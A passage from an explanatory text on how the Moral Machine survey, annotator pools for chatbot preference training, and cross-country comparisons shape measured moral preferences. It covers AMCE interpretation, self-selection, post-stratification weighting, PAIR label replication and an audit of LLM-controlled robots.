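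When all profiles were equally likely, being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 1.25 percentage points. It lowered support by 2.20 points when the profiles resembled real Republicans and raised it by 2.64 when they resembled real Democrats. These results come from a model fitted to the old answers, not from a new survey, so they depend on whether the model correctly captures how the attributes combine. For presidential candidates alone, changing the profiles made little difference because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) changes only when an attribute's effect varies with the other attributes and the survey's mix of profiles differs from the real one.

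### Which interactions does a simple model miss?

Moral Machine answers do contain such interactions. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) modeled 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model was a weighted sum with 22 parameters: one for each of the twenty characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. It correctly predicted 75.6% of unseen decisions. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same information in any way, reached 76.8%.

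Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the weighted sum lacked by finding dilemmas where its predictions differed from the network's. Comparing its predictions with the raw answers was less useful, because the largest discrepancies looked like flaws in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants let four people die to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. The researchers treat the result as noise, but chance alone could not produce it, since the standard error for 649 independent answers is under two percentage points. A recording fault or one visitor answering repeatedly seems more likely.

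The weighted sum made its worst genuine errors when people were crossing illegally in front of the car and animals were crossing legally in the other lane. In one case, the car had to hit either an elderly woman and a pregnant woman or a dog and a cat. The weighted sum predicted that 59% of participants would let the women die, because the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law added up to more than the difference in value between the women and the animals. The network predicted 26%, and only 5% of participants actually made that choice. Adding a rule that favours humans whenever they face animals fixed many of these errors, and similar rules for the site's other five contrasts also helped. After four rounds of additions, the readable model matched the network's 76.8%.

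Agrawal and colleagues interpret these rules as moral principles, but the rules may partly reflect the scenario design. Although the site never told respondents which contrast it was testing, three women facing three exactly matching men look like a question about gender, and respondents may have answered that question. If so, part of the effect comes from matching the groups and would disappear in a crash involving an ordinary mixture of people. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

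Three further interactions held up in new preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks:

- Participants saved criminals from death less often than other people when the alternative was a dog, by 11 to 28 percentage points.
- They excused children who crossed illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant.
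- When there was no signal and the car was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost like a lawbreaker. Women and athletes in the same position got the benefit of the doubt.

If the preference for women depends on whether there is a crossing signal, then the measured effect of gender depends partly on the share of dilemmas without signals, which the designers chose.

A gain of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy is small, so a weighted sum is adequate for most of the dilemmas the site showed. But its errors are concentrated in a few kinds of dilemma, so a system that used it would be wrong more often if those dilemmas were more common.

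### Does a positive AMCE mean that a majority agrees?

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. For example, suppose three people choose between kidney patients who are young or old, drink or don't, and have dependents or don't. Ann and Bob look first at drinking, then at dependents, and favour the younger patient only if the two are otherwise alike. Carla always picks the older patient.

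Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla take a survey that always pairs a young patient with an old one and varies two other attributes at random. Ann and Bob choose the young patient when the other attributes tie, which happens in a quarter of cases. In the rest, they ignore age and choose the young patient half the time, so overall they choose the young patient in 62.5% of cases. Carla always chooses the old patient. The average across the three is 41.7%, which gives youth an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of −0.17, even though two of the three prefer the younger of two otherwise identical patients. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled answers would learn a negative weight for youth and wrongly predict that most of them would choose the older patient in such a pair.

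The AMCE combines how many people favour an attribute with how much it matters to them compared with the other attributes. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, summarises the reply by Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who defend the AMCE as the average change in a candidate's share of the vote. In Imai's view, both sides are right about the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful, and that has to be judged case by case. Vote share is a natural measure for elections, where candidates differ in many ways at once. A system that scores kidney patients also has to compare people who differ in many ways. But the designers of a rule meant only for patients who are otherwise alike would need to know what most people choose in those cases.

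The Moral Machine's results could show a positive AMCE for a group that most respondents lean against. Each person's own effect is at most 1, so if most respondents leaned towards the old, the AMCE for youth would have to be below 0.5. The actual figure is 0.49, so this is barely possible, but it would take a very strange population in which nearly half always spare the young and everyone else leans imperceptibly towards the old. The gender effect of 0.12 is much weaker evidence of a majority for women, because it could come from 12% of people who always spare women and 88% who very slightly favour men. A large majority favoured women on Bigman and Gray's two-answer question, which makes this unlikely.

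### What the dilemmas leave out

Some combinations of characters hardly appear in the data. In the dilemmas about age, gender, fitness, status and species, both sides have the same number of characters, so respondents chose between, say, one child and three elderly people only in the random dilemma, one of the 13 in a session. A weighted-sum model's predictions about such trade-offs therefore rest mostly on the assumption that a group's value is the sum of its members' values.

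Other features never vary. In the dilemmas behind the published results, everyone in the car's path dies. The site had symbols for injury and for an unknown outcome, but used them only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. Awad and colleagues say that cases where harm is only possible are more common, and that cars will have to divide up the risk. But no answer in the dataset shows whether people would want a car to accept a 10% chance of killing five people to avoid a 60% chance of killing one, which would lower the expected number of deaths from 0.6 to 0.5.

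Race and disability are also missing from the twenty characters, so a model built on those characters would have to treat a wheelchair user as an ordinary adult. In the dilemmas, the car can identify doctors and criminals with certainty. Jaques objects in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that neither a person nor a car could tell this from someone's appearance. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) likewise accuses the project of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what driverless vehicles can decide.

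The journal that published the study later published another objection to it, a letter titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking* (Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin, 2019). Jaques argues in detail for a similar conclusion. People who must choose between two figures shown in little detail will use whatever distinguishes them, so showing status or fitness invites people to act on it. Asking about a single crash also hides what happens when the answer becomes a rule for every car. If cars always swerved away from children and towards the elderly, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars always drove onto the pavement to spare pedestrians in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road.

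Asking people what rule self-driving cars should follow, instead of what one car should do in a crash, may not be enough to change their answers. Bigman and Gray asked how the cars should be programmed, and nearly everyone given only two options still chose to save children over the elderly. But their question didn't spell out consequences like those in the car park example, which Jaques thinks people overlook.

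Awad and colleagues defended the project in 2018 by arguing that society needs to agree on rules for these dilemmas however rare they are. They added that nobody knows the true frequency, because drivers who die in a crash can't report having faced a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. These are good reasons to have rules, but they don't justify the particular mix of dilemmas. An AMCE is unaffected if all dilemmas are equally rare, but it can change if crashes at signals or involving children are rarer than the others.

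## Who answers these surveys, and can weighting correct for it?

An AMCE is an average over respondents as well as dilemmas, so it also depends on who takes part. Eckman (2025), in *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, explains that bias arises when the same characteristics affect both whether people respond and what they answer. If men visit a survey website more often than women but give the same answers, the surplus of men does not bias the average.

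### The Moral Machine's visitors

The Moral Machine's designers did not draw a sample from any population. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they modelled the website on personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. It crashed half an hour after launch, and press coverage kept traffic high. The biggest wave of visitors came in early October 2016, when the site twice reached the front page of Reddit. Others came through videos of popular streamers answering the dilemmas.

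The information about these people comes from an optional survey. In Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), the researchers report that only 586,000 of the 2.3 million users supplied usable details, about one in four. Of those who did, 27% were women and 2% chose "other", which leaves about 71% men. Most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. The team added the survey about four months after the June launch, so it probably missed most of the Reddit visitors.

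Awad and colleagues found that the people who took the survey had similar average marginal component effects (AMCEs) to the full set of users. They also compared men with women, older with younger users, and opposite ends of the scales for income, education, politics and religiosity. All nine AMCEs were positive in every group, so reweighting the sample by gender can't reverse an effect. It can change the size of an effect, since women favoured sparing women more strongly than men did.

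### Post-stratification in a small example

Post-stratification weights respondents so that each group has the same share in the sample as in the population. The weight for group *g* is

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where *P* is the group's share of the population and *S* its share of the sample. Suppose 100 people answer a dilemma that pits women against men:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 70% | 30% |
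| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| Share who spare the women | 54% | 64% |

Weighting raises the percentage of respondents who spare the women from 57% to 59%. The correction equals the change in the women's share of the sample (20 points) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' answers (10 points), so it is large only if both are large. Weighting also reduces precision. The weighted figure is about as precise as one from 84 equally weighted people, because half of it depends on only 30 women.

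Weighting assumes that participants resemble non-participants in the same group. Suppose that the men who took part were typical, but that only 50% of all women would spare the women, compared with 64% of those who took part. The true figure for the population would then be 52%, and weighting would have moved the estimate further from it, from 57% to 59%.

### The check on American respondents

Awad and colleagues applied post-stratification to the American users who had taken the survey. They sorted these users into 300 cells, using six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five education levels, and compared them with 15 million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of the cells. The researchers dropped the other 20 cells, which held less than 4% of the census records. For each remaining cell, they divided its share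 of the census records by its share of the sample and used the result as a weight in their regressions.

Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest effects stayed in the same order and hardly changed in size. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not produce the main American results.

The small change after weighting is weaker evidence about what a representative sample would have said, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. The weighting cells leave out race, religion, politics and interest in technology, and the analysis excluded everyone who gave vocational training as their education. The change may be small because age, gender, income and education have little to do with these preferences. In that case, an imbalance in them did no harm, but weighting by them can't remove a bias that comes from something else, such as whether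 people enjoy online quizzes about fatal crashes. The researchers also note that they would have to repeat the analysis for each of the other 129 countries in their cross-country comparison.

### Why 2.3 million visitors don't solve the problem

A larger sample doesn't reduce bias from self-selection or from the survey screen. If the public is evenly split on a dilemma and people on one side are 20% more likely to visit the website, they will make up 54.5% of the visitors, however many come.

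Two large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination made this kind of error. One run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults. By the end of May 2021 it estimated that 70% had received a vaccine, when official records showed 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The other, by the Census Bureau, was 14 points too high. The "big data paradox" in the Gazette's headline is the false certainty that such large samples give. Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* reports that a smaller survey by the polling company Ipsos was very accurate.

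Researchers discovered these errors because there was an official count of vaccinations. No such count exists for moral preferences, so a similar error in the Moral Machine could go unnoticed.

### Which population should the answers represent?

Weighting requires a target population, and Awad and colleagues defend a target other than the general public. They argue that their users represent people who are comfortable with technology and enthusiastic about driverless cars, and that such people are the most likely to have formed an opinion about the cars and to buy one. They add that their sample is less biased than many in psychology and behavioural economics.

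The defence works for a study of future customers if those customers resemble the visitors. Awad and colleagues concede that this means assuming a population that is 28% female, which is hard to verify. But a rule for driverless cars also affects pedestrians who will never own one. Elderly people are also scarce among the visitors, though the dilemmas are directly about them.

Pooling countries raises the same question. Among the countries that the researchers compared, the samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. A "global" preference can give every visitor the same weight, every country the same weight, or every country a weight that matches its population. Here is an invented example with three countries, in which the effect of age is 0.50 in A, 0.20 in B and 0.35 in C:

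| Weighting | Country A | Country B | Country C | "Global" effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By visitors | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.47 |
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.35 |
| By population | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.26 |

If the effect of lawfulness were 0.30 in all three countries, age would matter more than lawfulness under the first two weightings and less under the third.

Countries can be weighted by number of visitors, equally, or by population, and Awad and colleagues call all three choices justifiable and open to criticism. Weighting by visitors favours countries where the site went viral. Equal weights give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and would make each person in the smallest sample count about 4,400 times as much as each person in the largest. Weighting by population lets a few big countries dominate. Equal weights and population weights also assume that the visitors from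 each country resemble their compatriots. Whether the differences between countries are cultural is a separate question.

People who build models from the data also choose how much each country counts, sometimes without discussing it. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of 1.3 million individuals, so countries with more respondents had more influence on their system. Dong and colleagues gave each country one vote in their simulated elections.

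### Who rates chatbots' replies?

The annotators whom companies hire to compare chatbots' replies are also a selected group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* compiles what several early studies disclosed about them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 40 annotators, of whom 19 answered questions about themselves. About three-quarters of those 19 were under 35, and more of them lived in the Philippines or in Bangladesh than in the United States. In a study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 28 people supplied over 80% of the feedback. All 28 lived in the United States, and none was over 54. The 533 people in a study by Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind all lived in Britain and had a university degree.

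These figures are several years old, and companies' current annotator pools may look quite different. Public datasets rarely record annotators' demographics, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) still describes PRISM as unusual for doing so.

PRISM recruited its 1,500 participants from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and required them to speak English. It aimed for variety, and its participants were born in 75 countries, but 65% are white, 59% have a university degree, half are under 35, and nearly half live in the United States or Britain. Only 4% were born in Asia outside the Middle East, where more than half of the world's people live. The American and British samples approximately match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but they still include only people who do online tasks for money.

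The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired the annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The researchers also built a subset of 2,215 annotators, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. They avoid calling it representative because it isn't matched on education or region.

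Ordinary RLHF uses none of these details, but it still gives some people more influence than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the make-up of the labelling pool already determines how much each person influences the model. They compare RLHF to a lottery over annotators, in which someone who labels twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn. With a pool like Anthropic's, one of the same 28 people would be drawn more than four times in five.

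The resulting models may share a slant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores for answers to opinion questions with the answers that different demographic groups gave. The groups that matched best and worst were much the same across reward models. Similar annotator pools could cause this, but so could similar text in the models' earlier training.

### How much do annotators' traits explain?

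Weighting by age or religion helps only if these traits predict people's answers, and the evidence suggests they do so to a limited degree. PRISM tested whether identity predicted the topics people chose to discuss with a chatbot. After controlling for the type of conversation, it found that 11% of the associations between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and women talked more about gender than men. But most topics attracted a broad mixture of people.

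Ratings vary with background too. Among participants in the United States, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Participants who asked the same thing still disagreed about the replies, including the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. In research that Eckman and colleagues cite, annotators' political views and racial attitudes affected which messages they judged toxic. Few census tables record such attitudes, so weighting by them is hard.

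Zhang and colleagues found that preferences vary widely within countries. They commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of five countries, and asked participants to choose between replies that expressed different values. The replies varied on two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations, so knowing someone's nationality leaves a lot about their preferences unexplained.

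Even a modest link between identity and ratings can affect who benefits. PRISM repeatedly drew a small panel, picked the chatbot that the panel rated highest, and measured how much other participants liked it. Chatbots picked by panels of American men tended to suit the rest of the population less well than those picked by mixed panels. With panels of 100 white Americans, average satisfaction was slightly higher overall than with representative panels, but lower among non-white participants. No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular chatbot was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared alongside up to three others.

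### Copying the missing annotators

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the labels of under-represented annotators until each group's share of the labels matches its share of the target population.

Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but each tweet in a dataset has labels from six A annotators and three B annotators. The post-stratification weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method keeps one copy of each A label and two of each B label, which gives each tweet six labels of each type. When the scaled weights aren't whole numbers, the method rounds them.

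To test this, Eckman and colleagues used the 3,000 tweets from the experiment by Kern and colleagues and simulated new annotators. If a share *p* of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, a type A annotator did so with probability *p* − *β* and a type B annotator with probability *p* + *β*. They varied *β* from 0.05 to 0.30. With twice as many A annotators as B annotators, the average label is

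$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p-\beta) + \tfrac{1}{3}(p+\beta) = p - \tfrac{\beta}{3}$$

so at the largest *β* this pool understates the share who find a tweet offensive by ten percentage points. The researchers trained a text classifier, RoBERTa, on a balanced dataset, two unbalanced ones and one that PAIR had corrected.

They then measured calibration, here the average gap between a model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. The gap was larger for the models trained on unbalanced data, and it grew with *β*. The model trained on the corrected data did about as well as the one trained on balanced data.

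F1, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts, hardly differed between the four. A tweet that 80% of people find offensive still counts as offensive if the model predicts 70%, so a developer who checked only the verdicts would miss the distortion. The distortion matters for preference training, where the size of a majority determines the gap between two scores.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, which annotators had found in only 16.7% of cases. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation. If 5% of people call a tweet hate speech and *β* is 0.20, the rate among type A annotators can fall only to 0%, while the rate among type B annotators rises to 25%. The balanced pool then averages 12.5% and the unbalanced pool 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5%. If the test used the original share as the truth, as the researchers' definition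 implies, this would explain why the balanced data gave worse calibration than the unbalanced data at middling values of *β*. The problem disappears on tweets that between 40% and 60% of annotators called hate speech, and there PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

The simulation also made group membership the only systematic difference between annotators, and the researchers knew everyone's group. A real project has to assume both, but annotators sometimes misreport their details, and researchers may not know which traits matter for a task. Copying also repeats individual quirks, so if a pool contains one elderly annotator and the weights require ten, that person's mistakes enter the data ten times.

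A statistical model can reduce this last problem. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks chatbots with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Each chatbot has a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the final ranking weights the groups by their census shares. The adjustments are hierarchical, like the weights in Kim and colleagues' model, so a group with few raters gets an estimate close to the overall average.

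There is some evidence that rebalancing works with real annotators. *Democratic Preference Alignment* trained language models on PRISM ratings from a randomly drawn panel that met demographic quotas, and separately on everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection for such a panel. Both methods did better than ordinary training on the full pool. Training on the quota panel also consistently beat training on a US-representative group, so the method of balancing seems to matter. Eckman calls for more research on how to use weights in training and which population to weight to.

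Weighting cannot recover a preference that the options didn't let people express. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from the same model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security. A grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four replies are secular, a devout annotator can only choose among those. Giving that annotator's choice more weight would only teach the model which secular reply devout people prefer.

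## Do differences between countries come from culture or from the survey?

Visitors to the Moral Machine answered differently in different countries, and researchers have since used these differences to test whether AI systems respect local values. But the differences can also come from who took part in each country or how they understood the dilemmas, so two countries with the same values could appear to disagree.

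### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. For each one they calculated the nine AMCEs and converted them to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. An algorithm then merged the countries with the most similar scores into groups, and those groups into larger ones. The resulting tree has three main branches:

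| Cluster | Typical members | How its answers differed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for inaction |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preferences for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and French overseas territories | Stronger preferences for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

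The preferences for lawful pedestrians and for pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three clusters.

The answers also varied with other features of the countries. Respondents in more individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for humans over pets, for larger groups and for the young. Awad and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.50 for these three preferences, where 1 means that two rankings of the countries match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Respondents in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on people who crossed illegally. A one standard deviation increase in the rule of law went with a 3.4 percentage point increase in sparing people who crossed legally. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more.

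Some country estimates are very imprecise, because the samples range from 101 to 448,125 people. If 101 people each complete one session, together they judge 202 dilemmas about age, which gives the age effect a standard error of at least 0.06. The error for the largest sample is about 67 times smaller, but the clustering weights both countries equally. The two strongest age effects in the public data are for Guernsey and Réunion, and small territories often have extreme estimates by chance. However, such errors tend to weaken correlations across countries, so they are unlikely to have created the link with individualism.

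### What else could produce these gaps?

Apart from real differences in values, the gaps could come from different kinds of visitors, from translation, from different readings of the icons, or from different ways of using the response format. All of these except the choice of visitors concern measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. In symbols,

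$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{value}, \text{country}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{value})$$

so people with the same values should give each answer equally often, wherever they live.

Suppose that people in two countries spare the younger group 75% of the time when they recognise the older characters as elderly, and 50% of the time when they don't. Everyone in country A recognises them, but 30% of respondents in country B take them for ordinary adults. Respondents in country B then spare the younger group in 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5% of cases. The age effect is 0.50 in A and 0.35 in B, although people in both countries care equally about age.

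Awad and colleagues' checks deal best with translation. Two bilingual native speakers of each language translated the site from English and then back, which exposes many errors of meaning. The researchers also repeated the clustering using only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions. The same clusters appeared with small changes, mostly among countries with links to France. Spain also fell into the Western cluster, apart from the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. A shared language therefore doesn't explain the main pattern, though it may have caused some French-speaking places to cluster together.

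The same check can't rule out that people in different countries read the icons differently, because people who skip the descriptions rely entirely on the pictures. It would be more useful to look at people who had read the descriptions. If the gaps between countries were smaller among them, misread icons would be a likely cause.

Careless answering can't explain the clusters by itself. If a fifth of one country's respondents clicked at random, all nine of its effects would shrink by a fifth. But the Eastern cluster has weaker preferences on age and status and not on lawfulness, and the Southern cluster is above average on some attributes and below average on others. A response habit that affects only some attributes could still contribute to these differences. For example, people who object to choosing by gender might let the car stay on course in those dilemmas, which would weaken the gender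 effect and strengthen the inaction effect.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the site attracted different kinds of people in different countries. Awad and Dsouza recall that it was very popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian-language social network, so people in different countries found it by different routes. The site was entirely in English until November 2016, after its biggest wave of visitors. It later added nine languages, but not Turkish, Hindi or Indonesian, so many people in Turkey, India and Indonesia had to read English or stay away.

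Awad and colleagues suggest that self-selection may explain the link between income inequality and the preference for high status. Wealthier people may be overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries. Suppose the effect of status is 0.45 among wealthy people and 0.25 among everyone else in each of two countries. If wealthy people make up 40% of visitors from one country and 80% from the other, the recorded effects are 0.33 and 0.41. The researchers tested the effect of weighting only for the United States, so their test can't show whether the mix of visitors differs between countries.

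Their main argument for a cultural explanation is that the differences match other evidence. They divided the countries into nine smaller clusters and compared these with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which groups countries by culture using answers to the World Values Survey. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. Some clusters were odd, with Vietnam and Tunisia placed alongside the United States and Britain, and Brazil alongside Russia and Poland. Countries that differed more from the United States in the World Values Survey also tended to differ more from it in the Moral Machine, with a rank correlation of 0.49.

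Random error would not produce this agreement, but biases that vary with culture could. Wealth, internet access and knowledge of English differ between the regions on the map, and all affect who visits a website. The agreement is good evidence that the differences between countries follow a real pattern, but weaker evidence that values alone cause them.

### Trolley problems in other studies

Studies with other dilemmas can show which differences depend on the Moral Machine's design. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people judged three classic trolley cases on a separate part of the Moral Machine website. The experiments on order effects also used these cases, Switch, Loop and Footbridge, in which one person's death saves five. Every participant saw a written description beside the pictures, which made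 them less likely to misread the icons.

On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. The gap between Switch and Loop differed between countries with small samples but was similar in countries with larger ones, which suggests that chance caused much of the difference. Among countries with large samples, the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more, so chance is a poor explanation for that variation.

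Americans were much more willing to accept the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones. Awad and colleagues therefore warn that studies comparing only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

Like the Moral Machine, this study has a self-selected sample. Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The 2020 study cites a survey that instead used large random samples in the United States, Russia and China, and found Chinese participants less willing to accept the sacrifice in all three cases. A smaller study found Russians less willing than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but the large survey found no such difference between Russians and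 Americans.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. In all three groups, people were less willing to sacrifice someone when doing so required personal force, such as a push. They also tested whether personal force matters more when the death is intended, but the results for the Eastern and Southern groups depended on which participants were excluded. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all of the study's 45 countries accepted the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge.

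The cases therefore rank in the same order almost everywhere, and acceptance is lower in China than in the United States across different kinds of samples. The role of individualism is less clear. It was one of the stronger correlates of the Moral Machine's results, but Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and judgments of trolley dilemmas. These results may both be right because the two projects asked about different things. The Moral Machine's preference for larger groups includes cases where the car saves them by staying on course, while the trolley cases always require someone to act.

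A universal order also doesn't show where the order comes from. Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain it better than cultural norms, but according to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, they offer no evidence for this.

The 2020 study also found that people accept the sacrifice less often in societies with low relational mobility, where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67, and a few Asian countries produced most of the effect. One possible reason is that people who accept such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger problem where relationships are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues note that this pressure could change what people believe or only what they are willing to say. If it changes only what they say, the gap between countries is partly a survey artifact,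 and a model trained on the answers would learn people's caution about speaking openly as if it were a moral value.

### How a score of zero can hide a strong preference

An artifact can also enter after the survey is over, when someone converts the results to a new scale. The Moral Machine's public website presents each country's preferences as scores from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{country's AMCE} - \text{weakest AMCE}}{\text{strongest AMCE} - \text{weakest AMCE}}$$

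The weakest of the 117 countries it ranks gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, separately for each preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* uses these scores for four countries:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young over the old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
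| Higher over lower status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japanese respondents spared the larger group about 69% of the time, an AMCE of 0.374, so Japan's score of 0.00 does not mean they were indifferent to the number of lives. All 130 countries in the public data favoured larger, younger and higher-status groups to some degree.

The scale also makes moderate differences look extreme. On age, the strongest AMCE among the ranked countries in the audit is 0.585, and the audit's other figures imply that the weakest is about 0.32. China's score of 0.10 then corresponds to sparing the younger group about 67% of the time, and Mexico's score of 0.68 to about 75%.

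A country's score depends partly on which other countries are included, so it can change even if its respondents' answers don't. The website seems to leave out Guernsey and Réunion, which have the two strongest age effects in the full data. Including them would lower Mexico's age score from 0.68 to about 0.56.

A score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest countries, although the audit describes it as the median preference. The median country could score well above or below it. Scores for different preferences also aren't comparable, because each preference has its own scale. Japan scores 0.28 on age and 0.00 on number, even though its AMCEs are almost the same, at about 0.39 and 0.37.

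### A robot audit built on these scores

The audit tested whether language models that control robots would adapt to local preferences. Instead of fatal crashes, it used nine situations in which a robot must decide whom to help first, such as a child or a grandparent in distress. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 57,600 decisions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, with each language standing for one of the four countries.

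The main measure compares the countries in pairs. A pair counts as correct if the model favoured, say, the larger group more often in the country with the higher score:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct pairs} - \text{reversed pairs}}{\text{all pairs, including ties}}$$

The result was 0.086 overall, where 0 means no tendency to follow the human order. The best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. The stretched scale doesn't affect this measure because it uses only the order of the countries.

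The comparison between countries is less secure. In the audit, the models were well calibrated in about 31% of cases for the United States and Mexico, but in only 18% for China and Japan. To count as well calibrated, a model had to place a country correctly relative to the others and choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. A model that correctly chooses that side less often for Japan is more likely to fail the second condition. The Western advantage disappears when only the first condition is applied, with shares of 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan.

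The audit's results may also reflect a position effect, because the larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A. As a check, 5 or 10 percentage points were subtracted from every rate of choosing A, which hardly changed the results. But subtracting the same amount from every country's rates almost never changes the order of the countries, so this check could not have revealed much. Swapping the options would have tested for the effect directly.

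The situation often mattered more than the country. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the young in 14 of 16 sets of decisions about care, but favoured the old in 13 of 16 about public services. The audit used one scenario for each combination of dilemma and setting, so it can't show whether the setting or the details of the scenario caused this difference. The researchers also assume that countries keep the same order when the question changes from whom to spare in a crash to whom to help first, and acknowledge that they could not verify this.

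### What does "aligned with a country" mean?

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models' answers to Moral Machine-style dilemmas in over 100 languages with the Moral Machine's human answers. Most models did not match human preferences closely, but the match was about as good in languages with little training text as in widely used ones.

The Moral Machine ran in only ten languages, so for most of the languages in this test, the human answers come from people who used the site in another language. A low score in Swahili could mean that the model differs from Swahili speakers, or that Swahili speakers who answer an English website differ from those who don't. Equal scores across languages show that models match these human answers equally well, but not that they represent each language's speakers equally well.

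Pooling countries creates a different problem, because the average may describe nobody. Suppose that two countries of equal size have these AMCEs:

| | Age | Lawfulness | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Country B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Pooled average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Lawfulness ranks first in the pooled data, although it ranks second in both countries. A model that matched either country perfectly would be a straight-line distance of 0.28 from the pooled target. A model that matched the pooled values would get a perfect score, even though its first priority would be wrong for both countries.

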